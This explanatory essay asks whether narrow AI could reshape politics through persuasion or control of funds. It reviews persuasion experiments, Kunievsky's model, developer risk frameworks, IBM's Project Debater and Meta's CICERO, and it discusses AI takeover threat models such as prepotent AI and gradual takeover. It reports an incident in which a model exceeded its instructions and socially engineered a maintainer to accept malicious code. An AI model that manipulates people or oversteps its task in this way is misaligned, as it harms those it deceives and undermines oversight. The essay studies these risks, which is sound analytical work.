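# Could narrow AI transform politics through persuasion and control of money, without general intelligence?

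## What narrow, general and transformative mean, and how influence becomes policy

An AI system might change who governs a country, or which laws pass, even if it can't do most of what a person can. The obvious ways it might do this are persuasion (communication that changes what a person believes, prefers or does) and control over where money goes.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, set a chatbot to argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of tuition at American public colleges. The chatbot ran on a language model, which is trained on text and can write and converse. One participant objected that the policy would strain resources meant for legal residents. The chatbot granted that the concern was fair, asked what lay behind it, and then raised a new point, that many of these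 students have no legal route to residency. The participant agreed to hear more. A campaign that could hold such conversations with millions of voters, and often persuade them, would have a capability no party has had before.

An AI that controls money could influence policy without persuading anyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars by itself. Suppose a system of the second kind ran several large pension funds and sold the bonds of any government that let its deficit grow. If borrowing costs rose as a result, the finance minister might well drop a spending plan.

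Neither picture describes ordinary politics today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, AI is being used for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely.

### Narrow and general intelligence

Narrow AI is capable in one domain or a few, such as persuasion or trading, but not across most human tasks. General intelligence is the ability to perform most cognitive tasks at about human level or above. A machine with that ability is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001.

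Definitions of AGI differ mainly in where they set the bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile might show a system beating the median adult on all ten faculties, or far exceeding people on some and falling far short on others. A purely persuasive system would presumably score highest on social cognition and language production, and lower elsewhere.

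Narrow and general are better understood as the ends of a range than as two categories. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an influential 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues for using only these two categories, and proposed five levels instead. Level 1 is mastery of a single task, such as one game. Level 2 covers a family of closely related tasks, level 3 several domains that require different mental abilities, level 4 most human cognitive domains, and level 5 all of them. A program that only trades or only persuades would be at level 1 or 2. General intelligence, as defined above, begins at about level 4.

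The chatbots in most persuasion research fall between the two ends. They are general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as systems that perform a variety of tasks and are not specialised for one function or domain. The same report calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel on hard tests but fail at some basic tasks. An experiment in which such a chatbot argues about immigration therefore tests a narrow use of a broad system. The result applies to a narrow system only to the extent that persuading people does not depend on the chatbot's other abilities.

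The breadth of a system's abilities is separate from the breadth of its effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score "efficacy", an agent's causal impact, on its own scale from 0 to 5. The score rises with how much the agent can control and how consequential its surroundings are. A Waymo self-driving car scores only 2 for generality, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists self-driving cars as narrow systems. But the Waymo scores 4 for efficacy because it moves a heavy object through traffic with no human in between. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, scores 3 for generality but only 2 for efficacy, because it affects the world only through the people who read its output.

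That scoring still allows for large effects from persuasion, which always works through people. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, an agent that acts only through human intermediaries can reach 4 if it has comprehensive control over what they do. Whether any system could have that much control is an empirical question.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialised agents to cause trouble within their own domains but think them unlikely to produce systemic effects across many sectors. This reasoning may not hold for politics, because politics sets the rules for all the other domains. Unlike a system that plays Go, a system that changed who writes the tax code, the labour law and the defence budget could affect many sectors while working in only one.

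### How large a change counts as transformative

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Most later writing starts from this definition. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change, because other people apply the word to much smaller ones.

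Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment or most wages in 2016, at about the cost of a human worker. Or it could be part of an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition. None of these requires human-like breadth, and Karnofsky says a system might qualify by outperforming humans in a small number of domains. A persuasion or investment system could qualify only in the third way, which sets a very high bar.

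In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found existing uses of "transformative" too loose and proposed three grades. All three require "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. The middle grade, plain "transformative AI", could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could also change the trends in human progress and well-being on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This last grade matches Karnofsky's definition, so the unqualified term is best kept for his meaning. People might still be able to stop a radically transformative system, unlike prepotent AI, which humanity could not stop and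 whose deployment would change the world at least as much as humanity has.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer "transformative" to "human-level AI" because the older term is poorly defined and describes how closely a machine resembles a person, when what matters is its effect on society. The older term also implies that most concern should wait for human-like systems. They think that wider use of the kind of AI already available could reach the lowest grade of transformative AI, and they give surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples.

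A lasting shift in a country's politics would meet that lowest grade, narrowly transformative. An election swung by chatbots would not qualify on its own, because voters can reverse it at the next one. It would qualify if the winners used their term to prevent that reversal, for instance by rewriting the rules on who may vote or stand. A shift could also qualify without giving any side a permanent advantage, which is closer to the nuclear comparison. If every party had to campaign through persuasive machines because its rivals did, the conduct of politics might have changed for good.

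Such a shift might qualify for a higher grade of transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that AI surveillance might have wider effects if it led to robust authoritarianism, and the same reasoning would apply to a government that AI had brought to power through persuasion or money. But whether the shift deserved that higher grade would depend on what the government did over the following decades, and much of that would have causes other than AI.

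### From speech to policy

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller described the first two steps from a message to a changed opinion. A person must receive the message and then accept it. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, receiving a message means being exposed to it and understanding it, which people do more when they are more engaged with the issue. The summary adds that people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.

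The two rules work in opposite directions because people who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the people who follow politics closely receive a message and 10% of those accept it, so 9% of the group change their minds. Among people who follow politics a little, 50% receive it and 40% of those accept it, so 20% change their minds. Among people who ignore politics, 10% receive it and 70% of those accept it, so 7% change their minds. A better argument can't persuade more people in this last group unless it reaches them. *The RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, therefore tests first who received the parties' messages on free trade and then who accepted them. Chen and colleagues applied the same division to chatbots and criticized earlier work for looking almost entirely at acceptance.

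Three more steps separate an accepted argument from a policy. First, the person has to keep the new view. In Zaller's model, as MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides describe it, people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations most accessible at that moment, and those from a conversation that ended a minute ago are very accessible. Second, the person has to act on the view. Twenty years after his book, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, stood by its core model but took seriously Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans who pick up opinions from their leaders "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". Third, the action has to change a result, which takes either enough votes to decide a seat or a decision by someone in office. The psychologist William McGuire counted twelve steps, as The Communication Initiative relates, but five are enough to show where a campaign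 can fail.

The share of an audience that acts on a message is the product of four numbers: the share of the audience that receives it, the share of recipients who accept it, the share of those who keep the view, and the share of those who then act on it. This product can never exceed the smallest of the four, so one weak step limits the whole chain. If half of the recipients already accept a message, a perfect persuader can at most double the share of the audience that acts.

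Exposure can limit persuasion even when the persuader owns the chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot instructed to slip arguments about a universal basic income into ordinary conversations. After eight weeks, the subject had never come up for 40% of the people assigned to it.

The multiplication is only a first approximation. People repeat arguments to their friends, which spreads a message beyond its original audience. The chain is also much shorter when the target is a single official, since one minister who receives the message, accepts it and acts on it may be enough.

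### From money to policy

The steps on the money side are control of funds, allocation, and a change in what organisations or officials do.

Control comes in degrees. A program that recommends trades leaves the decision to a person, who may ignore its advice or approve everything unread. A program that executes trades has more control, but only within limits set by its owners, who can usually take the money back. Allocation means that money goes somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. If a program sells a company's shares and another investor buys them at nearly the same price, the company may not notice. Finally, a firm must respond by changing its plans, or a government by changing its budget, because funding has become cheaper, more expensive or conditional. As with speech, a failure at any step stops the rest. A program could manage a trillion dollars and have no effect on policy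 if it bought what everyone else was buying.

Money that AI directs is also different from money that AI has earned for somebody. When the founder of an AI company spends a fortune on an election, a person chooses the candidates and the sums. Such spending may greatly affect politics, but it is evidence about the power of wealth rather than the abilities of narrow AI.

The two chains can join because campaigns spend much of their money on getting voters' attention, which is the receiving step. A system that allocated advertising budgets well could therefore strengthen persuasion at the step where it is often weakest.

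### How researchers measure an effect

Opinions change even without persuasion, and people who choose to talk politics with a chatbot differ from those who do not. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to receive either the persuasive message or, as a control, nothing or something irrelevant. The effect is the difference in opinion between the groups afterwards. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the control group watched a video unrelated to immigration.

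That difference can be reported in several units, which are easy to confuse and can give different impressions of how long persuasion lasts. The chatbot conversations moved people by 0.363 points on an index that averaged three questions, each answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On the tuition question alone, the share of people in support rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the effect on the index was 0.206 points, a little over half of the original, while the effect on the share of supporters was about 5 percentage points, well under half.

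The gap arises partly because the units reflect changes among different people. Suppose ten people in a hundred move from "neutral" to "agree". The average rises by 0.1 points and the share in support rises by 10 percentage points. If the same ten move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", the average again rises by 0.1 points, but the share in support doesn't change. Some studies cause worse confusion by recording agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and also reporting their results in percentage points. A rise of 10 in average agreement might mean that everybody warmed slightly to a policy, with hardly anyone changing sides, or that a tenth of the people went from total opposition to total support. The share who switch sides is what matters for an election, though it is measured from survey answers rather than votes.

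To compare studies that used different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale and 21 percentage points on a hypothetical ballot proposal, with neutral answers counted as votes against. The eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points, or 1 percentage point. Effects measured in SDs also depend on how much people's opinions differ, so the same half-point shift looks twice as large when answers vary half as widely.

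The average effect of 0.034 SD covers everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including the 40% who never encountered the argument. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.057 SD among them, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains part of the shortfall, but most of it is because the covert arguments had little effect on the people who did encounter them.

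## The argument that one strong ability could be enough

Many arguments that AI might take power from people start with superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than humans in nearly every field. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala argued that this starting point is too restrictive. A superintelligence would be dangerous because it had the abilities needed to take control, and a machine might have those abilities without the others. Sotala called them "crucial capabilities" and focused on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. They could emerge at any point between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence.

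Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument for politics in one place. Put together from several authors, it has five premises:

1. A system can learn to persuade people, or to allocate money, without general ability.
2. Politics gives these abilities unusual leverage.
3. Defences improve more slowly than the abilities do.
4. The resulting changes are hard to reverse.
5. All of this can happen before general AI arrives.

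The conclusion that narrow AI could transform politics requires all five premises, though weaker conclusions need fewer. For instance, a persuasive system might still decide an election even if the resulting changes were easy to reverse.

### Dangerous without being clever

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also argue that a dangerous system need not be general. They introduce the idea of prepotent AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and which humanity couldn't stop. They count the change as unstoppable only if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

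Critch and Krueger use the analogy of a virus to argue that an AI doesn't need broad abilities to threaten humanity. A virus can kill an animal as a side effect of copying itself, though it isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to solve the specific problem of getting past the immune system. They suggest that research ability beyond that of the world's best scientists, very fast self-replication, or "social acumen" might let an AI do the same to humanity. By social acumen they mean the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Their example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the words of one man during a time of geopolitical unrest.

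That example is better evidence that speech can contribute to an enormous catastrophe than that it can cause one alone. Hitler had general intelligence, and he also had a party, a paramilitary force and an economic depression to exploit. Allied armies were also able to stop his regime, destroying it twelve years after it took power.

A system that could only persuade would also have difficulty meeting the definition of prepotence. It would act through the people it had convinced, and if they all agreed to stop, it would lose its power. Persuasion protects a system by preventing that agreement, but Critch and Krueger assume in their test that people have already agreed. To pass, a persuader would first have to talk people into handing over something that works without them, such as automated factories or weapons. Critch and Krueger also recognise a separate category of AI that leads to human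 extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. A persuader seems more likely to achieve a political version of this, in which voters could reverse course but never do.

In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala adds that there is no fixed level of skill at which an AI becomes dangerous. How good an AI must be at biological warfare to threaten the world depends on how good the world is at defending itself. Position matters too, because a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to use a nuclear arsenal. By the same reasoning, a mediocre persuader that a president trusts may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that nobody listens to. But Sotala is describing a "dumb" AGI, a general system that isn't superhuman in every domain, so the argument doesn't settle whether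 a system could have one of these abilities and little else.

### Learning to persuade without learning everything else

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that narrow AI could transform politics. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post he labelled as speculation, lists six kinds of tool. An analyser works out which messages succeed with which people. A feeder, such as a search engine or the algorithm behind a news feed, chooses what people see. A chatbot talks to its target directly, while a coach follows a conversation between two people and tells one of them what to say next. The last two are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that could make another AI switch sides. Kokotajlo didn't expect such inputs to work on humans.

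Analysers and feeders don't need to hold a conversation, so they are the clearest examples of narrow systems. In a later comment, Kokotajlo was unsure whether chatbots would ever matter much and suggested that other tools might always be better. Most persuasion experiments test chatbots, so they may miss the tools that matter most.

Most of these tools already existed in weak form, and Kokotajlo saw no reason they couldn't improve a great deal before AGI. Language models were advancing quickly and had made it easy to measure things like a user's ideology, which developers could then train a system to change. A tool with records of millions of conversations might also perfect tactics that no human has enough experience to refine. He imagined a tactic of flustering people of a certain type about one subject, sympathising, and returning a week later with a related argument. In his invented figures,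 this raises the share who go along with the argument from 10% to 50%.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives three reasons why manipulation suits narrow training. Data are plentiful because many people can provide detailed feedback. The task is fairly isolated, since manipulating one person depends little on the rest of the world. And human psychology is stable enough that the data don't go out of date. A narrow system that couldn't out-argue people in general might therefore still become very good at emotional manipulation, especially of people who weren't on their guard.

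These reasons apply better to a single conversation than to a political campaign. A system can find out within minutes whether somebody clicked, donated or reported a new opinion, but not how that person voted, because ballots are secret, and elections are years apart. Training would therefore reward success at the early steps between a message and a policy, and might do little for the later ones. A campaign isn't isolated either, since its results depend on the economy, scandals and what its opponents do.

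Machines may master persuasion late. People have competed to influence each other for as long as they have lived in groups, so evolution has probably improved human skill at persuasion, and at resisting it, more than human skill at mathematics. The best human persuaders may therefore be harder to surpass.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) concludes that AI persuades people better than professionals do in the laboratory, but probably not in the real world. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies of influence with over 80,000 participants. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Results from general-purpose models don't establish that a narrow system would do as well, but researchers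 have made small models much more persuasive by training them to persuade.

Using influence well over several years, however, seems to take general planning ability, because a political movement has to choose its issues, find allies and recover from setbacks. AISI describes a 2026 incident in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions. It used social engineering, meaning deception or pressure aimed at people instead of machines, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model was a broad system, and persuasion was one step in its plan.

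A reader objected to the subtitle of Kokotajlo's post, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", arguing that an AI without goals would have no reason to take over. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase had been a mistake. He still thought "takeover" might fit, as an odd case, if an ideology became entrenched and spread with the help of AI tools. People would then supply the planning and strategic understanding, and the tools would supply the persuasion.

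With this reply, the argument holds, but it becomes an argument about people using narrow AI as a tool. Parties, companies and governments already employ strategists, so the tool could change politics without being able to plan. It would give some people more power over others without having aims of its own.

Narrow training seems better suited to trading than to persuasion in some ways, because profit and loss can be measured quickly and exactly, and market data are abundant. But markets change in response to traders' strategies, so the data go out of date faster than data on human psychology. Making a profit also doesn't give a system influence unless it controls where the money goes. It might gain that control without any formal authority. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against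 it. Such a system might need to excel at only one kind of decision.

### How much a small advantage is worth

Politics can turn small differences into large ones. A party can usually pass its laws with 51% of the seats but not with 49%. So Kokotajlo thinks persuasion doesn't have to be perfect to change the world. He would consider a tool a big deal if it helped an idea spread 10% better or made people 30% more likely to agree to a request.

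How much a 10% improvement matters depends on how the idea spreads. Suppose each person who hears it passes it on to 0.5 others on average. A campaign that reaches 100 people directly then reaches 200 in total (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). With a 10% improvement, each person passes it on to 0.55 others and the total is about 222. If each person instead passes it on to 0.95 others, the total is 2,000. The same improvement raises 0.95 to 1.045, and because that is above 1, the idea keeps spreading until it runs out of new people. Elections have thresholds too. If one voter in a hundred switches sides, the margin changes by two percentage points, which can decide a close race but not a landslide.

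An AI's political influence also depends on whom it targets. Ngo separates "AI propaganda", in which a campaign uses a fairly weak tool on many voters, from "AI mind-hacking", in which an interest group uses a much stronger one on particular politicians. Persuading one minister may have more effect than persuading a million voters, but Ngo expects mind-hacking to meet more resistance. Governments would quickly ban the most direct forms, and elites would act quickly to protect themselves. Monitoring software could also flag the unusual things an AI would have to do to take hold of a person's mind. Propaganda would affect each person less, but governments would find it harder to suppress, and its audience would be less informed and less careful. Ngo's main worry about propaganda is that it could stir up anger and division, which a would-be dictator could use to justify extreme measures.

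### From persuasion to money and back

An advantage in persuasion might also grow by itself, because persuasion raises money, which buys the reach to persuade more people. Kokotajlo similarly argues that bigger ideologies have more money and data to build better persuasion tools, and that these tools improve with use. He thinks a few strong ideologies would probably soon crowd out many of the others.

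Let r be the number of dollars a campaign raises from each dollar it spends on persuasion. If r is 0.5, an initial $1 million brings in $500,000, which brings in $250,000, and so on. Total spending comes to $2 million, twice the original budget, before the money runs out. If r is 1.2, each round raises a fifth more than the one before, and the tenth brings in about six times the original sum. The argument therefore works only if r stays above 1.

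The return on money spent persuading donors is unlikely to stay high for long, though how soon it falls depends on what persuasion costs. A campaign approaches its most willing donors first, so each new round reaches people who are harder to convince, and rivals are asking the same people for money. Donors are also a committed minority, and a message that gets them to give may not win over an undecided voter. A trading program that reliably beat the market could supply the money instead, but the extra money would still have to buy a useful amount of extra persuasion.

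The feedback loop through data may be more robust, because a tool can learn from every conversation it holds at little extra cost. The advantage would then go to whoever ran the most popular service, whether or not that was a political party. Kokotajlo later suggested that ideologies whose supporters control technology platforms would benefit most.

### Whether defences keep up

Kokotajlo thinks defences might lag mainly because persuasion tools improve along with AI and large-scale data collection, which are both advancing quickly. He also points to faster feedback. People have learned to see through older propaganda, but its makers learned from slow and noisy signals, whereas a modern tool can learn constantly from an entire population. There may also be an "overhang" of tools that nobody has built because they seem unethical or risky. Once they became cheap and safe enough, somebody would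 build one, and richer groups would follow with better versions. Even so, Kokotajlo expects progress to be gradual and defences to improve. His central forecast is that society becomes somewhat, but not massively, worse at working out what is true.

Unlike software, people change their behaviour when they notice somebody is exploiting them. If people turn out to be very vulnerable to manipulation, Ngo expects protection against it to become as common as spam filters, though he isn't sure defenders would have as large an advantage as they do against spam. A new method of influence may therefore work best in the first election where a party uses it, before voters and journalists recognise it.

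Some defences against persuasion would themselves change politics. Kokotajlo begins his post with the writer Benquo's question of whether people without trusted filters would dismiss clever arguments and look only at whether the speaker seems friendly. Such people would be hard to manipulate through argument, but good arguments couldn't persuade them either.

Rival parties using the same tools might also cancel out each other's efforts. Kokotajlo considers a hopeful version, in which everyone has powerful software for making arguments and so the side that is right wins more often. He finds it improbable, since decades of internet use don't seem to have had that effect, and he expects some groups to have much better tools than others.

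### A model of politics with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) examines what a ruling elite would do if persuasion became cheap, both with and without a rival. The model has two possible policies, 0 and 1. In each period, the elite learns which policy it wants. It wants policy 1 with probability π, regardless of what it wanted before. A share p of the public supports policy 1. The elite can enact policy 1 only if p is at least one half, and policy 0 only if p is at most one half. It gains H if it enacts the policy it wants and nothing otherwise.

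In the model, the elite can move public support from p to p′ before choosing a policy, at a cost of c(p′ − p). The cost is the same in both directions and rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%. AI's main role in the model is to lower this cost, so the model doesn't require the AI to have any general ability.

In the final period, the elite will pay up to H to get its way. Let Δ be the shift in public support that costs exactly H. If the public opposes the elite but is within Δ of an even split, the elite moves support to one half and gets its policy; otherwise it gives up. Kunievsky's numerical examples set the cost of a shift x at kx², so Δ = √(H/k). With H = 1 and k = 25, for example, the elite can afford to shift 20% of the public. If AI cuts k to a quarter of that, the limit doubles to 40%. Once k falls below 4,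 the elite can afford to overcome even unanimous opposition.

An elite that looks ahead may spend money even when the public already agrees with it. Suppose k is 25 and 70% of the public supports the policy the elite wants today. If the elite wants the opposite next time, it will have to shift 20% of the public at a cost of 1, which is everything it stands to gain. If it instead spends 0.25 now to lower support to 60%, it still gets today's policy, and a later reversal would cost only another 0.25. Spending early costs 0.25 for certain and saves 0.75 later if the elite's wishes change, so without discounting it is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a change is above one third.

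Kunievsky proves a general version of this result, which he calls the "polarization pull". A single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, and it moves opinion faster when persuasion gets cheaper. Polarization here means only that opinion is evenly divided, whether or not the two sides dislike each other.

Kunievsky then adds a rival elite that always wants the opposite policy and alternates in power with the first. An evenly split public is now a risk to the elite in office, because its successor can reverse the policy at almost no cost. If the elite instead moves support to Δ above or below one half, reversing the policy costs the successor as much as it gains. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". With k = 25, they are at 30% and 70% support. Rivalry can therefore give rulers a reason to build consensus.

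Semi-locks depend on persuasion being expensive. At a quarter of the cost, an elite would need to bring 90% of the public to one side to deter its successor, and below k = 4 no majority would be large enough. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, opinion converges on an even split when persuasion is cheap because neither elite can deter the other.

In this model, giving both sides the same tools stops either side from making its policies permanent, though it doesn't restore ordinary politics. Each elite tends to get the policies it wants while in office and lose them afterwards. That counts against the premise that the changes would be hard to reverse.

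The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, public opinion stays where the last elite left it, whereas the average effect of the chatbot conversations that Chen and colleagues studied shrank by more than two fifths in five weeks. If persuasion fades that quickly, an elite gains little by preparing public opinion years in advance. The model's citizens also never learn to resist persuasion, and the elite out of office can't campaign. Most importantly, the two elites take turns in office on a fixed schedule, so persuasion can affect policy but not who governs.

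### Whether the change would last

Winners who rewrote the electoral rules to stay in office might also deny their rivals the tools, which would bring politics closer to Kunievsky's case of a single elite. Ngo thinks a small group with sufficiently advanced AI might hold power indefinitely, because a ruler needs fewer supporters as machines take over more of the work of control. But he means AI that gives its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else, far more than a persuasion tool would provide.

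New values might also last because the people who hold them don't want their old ones back. Kokotajlo expects groups to use persuasion tools on their own members, to make them more faithful and prevent splits. Linch (2026) warns in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that very persuasive AI could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. This could happen without a takeover.

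A victory won with AI might not last. Ngo observes that the treatment of slaves, women and non-Europeans improved over the last few centuries even though these groups started with little power. He gives much of the credit to the moral concerns of elites, backed by public opinion, which prevailed even where reform was very expensive, as ending the slave trade was for Britain. Similar pressure could undo a victory won with AI, unless the winners used the same tools to weaken that pressure. The premise that the change would be irreversible therefore looks like the hardest for a persuasion tool to satisfy without help from laws, police or an unusually loyal following.

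### Whether it would happen before general AI

Linch thinks AI's ability to influence people is well within the human range today and is reasonably likely to go well beyond the best humans in the near future. A superhuman persuader might therefore exist before a system that can do most cognitive work. But the argument holds only if the gap between the two is long enough for politics to change, which happens slowly. In a two-year gap, many countries would hold at most one national election.

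Narrow and general AI may also be hard to tell apart. Many of the most persuasive AI systems are general-purpose models, and the work that makes them more persuasive may make them better at other things too. Sotala describes a "gradual takeover" in which companies, governments and individuals hand decisions to narrow systems, and later upgrades turn some of these into general ones. If politics changed during such a transition, it might be impossible to tell which kind of AI caused the change.

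In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The argument needs a stronger claim, that AI could become a superhuman persuader before it reaches even human-level general intelligence. Altman could be right even if AI reached human-level general intelligence first, became a superhuman persuader next, and surpassed people at everything else later.

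### How AI developers rate the risk

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for handling dangerous abilities in new models. The other three were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Political persuasion fits the last requirement poorly, because its effects usually build slowly and voters may be able to undo them. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

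Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion among the risks it was still researching. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm by doing so. To see how close its models are to that threshold, Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments to measure how well a model manipulates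 people and how readily it tries.

Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model that reaches it, because it thinks the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Google thus takes the risk seriously but is more hopeful about society's defences than the argument, which assumes that they lag.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's public risk categories in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document meant to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. The company prefers to monitor for influence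 operations after release instead of testing beforehand how well models can manipulate people. This monitoring covers people who use OpenAI's services, but not a group that trains a small persuasive model and runs it on its own computers.

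## Does persuasive skill depend on general ability?

The argument's first premise is that a system can learn to persuade without learning much else. Before language models could converse well, engineers who wanted a machine to argue or negotiate had to build one for that purpose. Two of these machines were closer to narrow persuaders than today's chatbots are.

### Two machines built to argue and negotiate

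In 2012, IBM began work on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a human champion live. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could do this, so they divided the work among four modules, which they describe in *An autonomous debating system* (2021). The first searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim or gave evidence about the topic, and classified each as for or against. The second stored arguments that people had written or edited in advance for use in many debates, such as the point that bans create black markets. The third listed claims the opponent might make, looked for them in a transcript of the opponent's speech, and supplied replies. The last module removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template.

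Slonim and colleagues tested Project Debater by asking reviewers to rate opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing who or what had written them. Its speeches scored well above those of every other automatic system, including one based on the early language model GPT-2, and slightly below those of expert human debaters. But reviewers can rate a speech highly without being persuaded by it.

The live debates tested persuasion more directly, because the side that gained more audience votes won. In February 2019 Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against the debate champion Harish Natarajan. It had little room to gain, since 79% of the audience already agreed with its position. When the research appeared in 2021, Nature Asia reported that the system had yet to win a debate.

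Some of the mistakes made by Slonim and colleagues' debating system came from a lack of general understanding. For example, given a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it produced arguments about livestock. Slonim and colleagues called debating a "composite" task, one that needs many skills at once, and presumed that no single end-to-end system could easily do it. Language models have since made that view outdated. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that language models now persuade people better than champion debaters do in text conversations.

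Meta's CICERO plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players need allies to advance, but promises aren't binding. To build CICERO, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) took a fairly small language model trained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from online games.

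CICERO combines this dialogue model with a planner that predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. The planner models each player as maximising u − λD, where u is the player's expected result, D is how far the player departs from the way people usually play, and λ is the weight on D. It then chooses a move for CICERO and a move for the other player, picking the one that would help CICERO most among those the other player is likely to accept. The dialogue model writes a message to match both moves, and filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

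CICERO played 40 games in an online league and averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Winning at Diplomacy was poor evidence of persuasive skill. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between CICERO and people, of which CICERO won 20. Before any talking began, they recorded each player's planned moves. They counted a player as persuaded if the player made a move that someone had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. By this measure, CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other.

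In separate games between copies of CICERO, exchanging meaningful messages instead of random ones gained a player at most about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. Starting as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. CICERO's strength therefore came mostly from its planner.

Suspicion may partly explain why CICERO was weak at persuading people. The players knew a machine was taking part, and they judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet CICERO was less likely than the human players to break a commitment.

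### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

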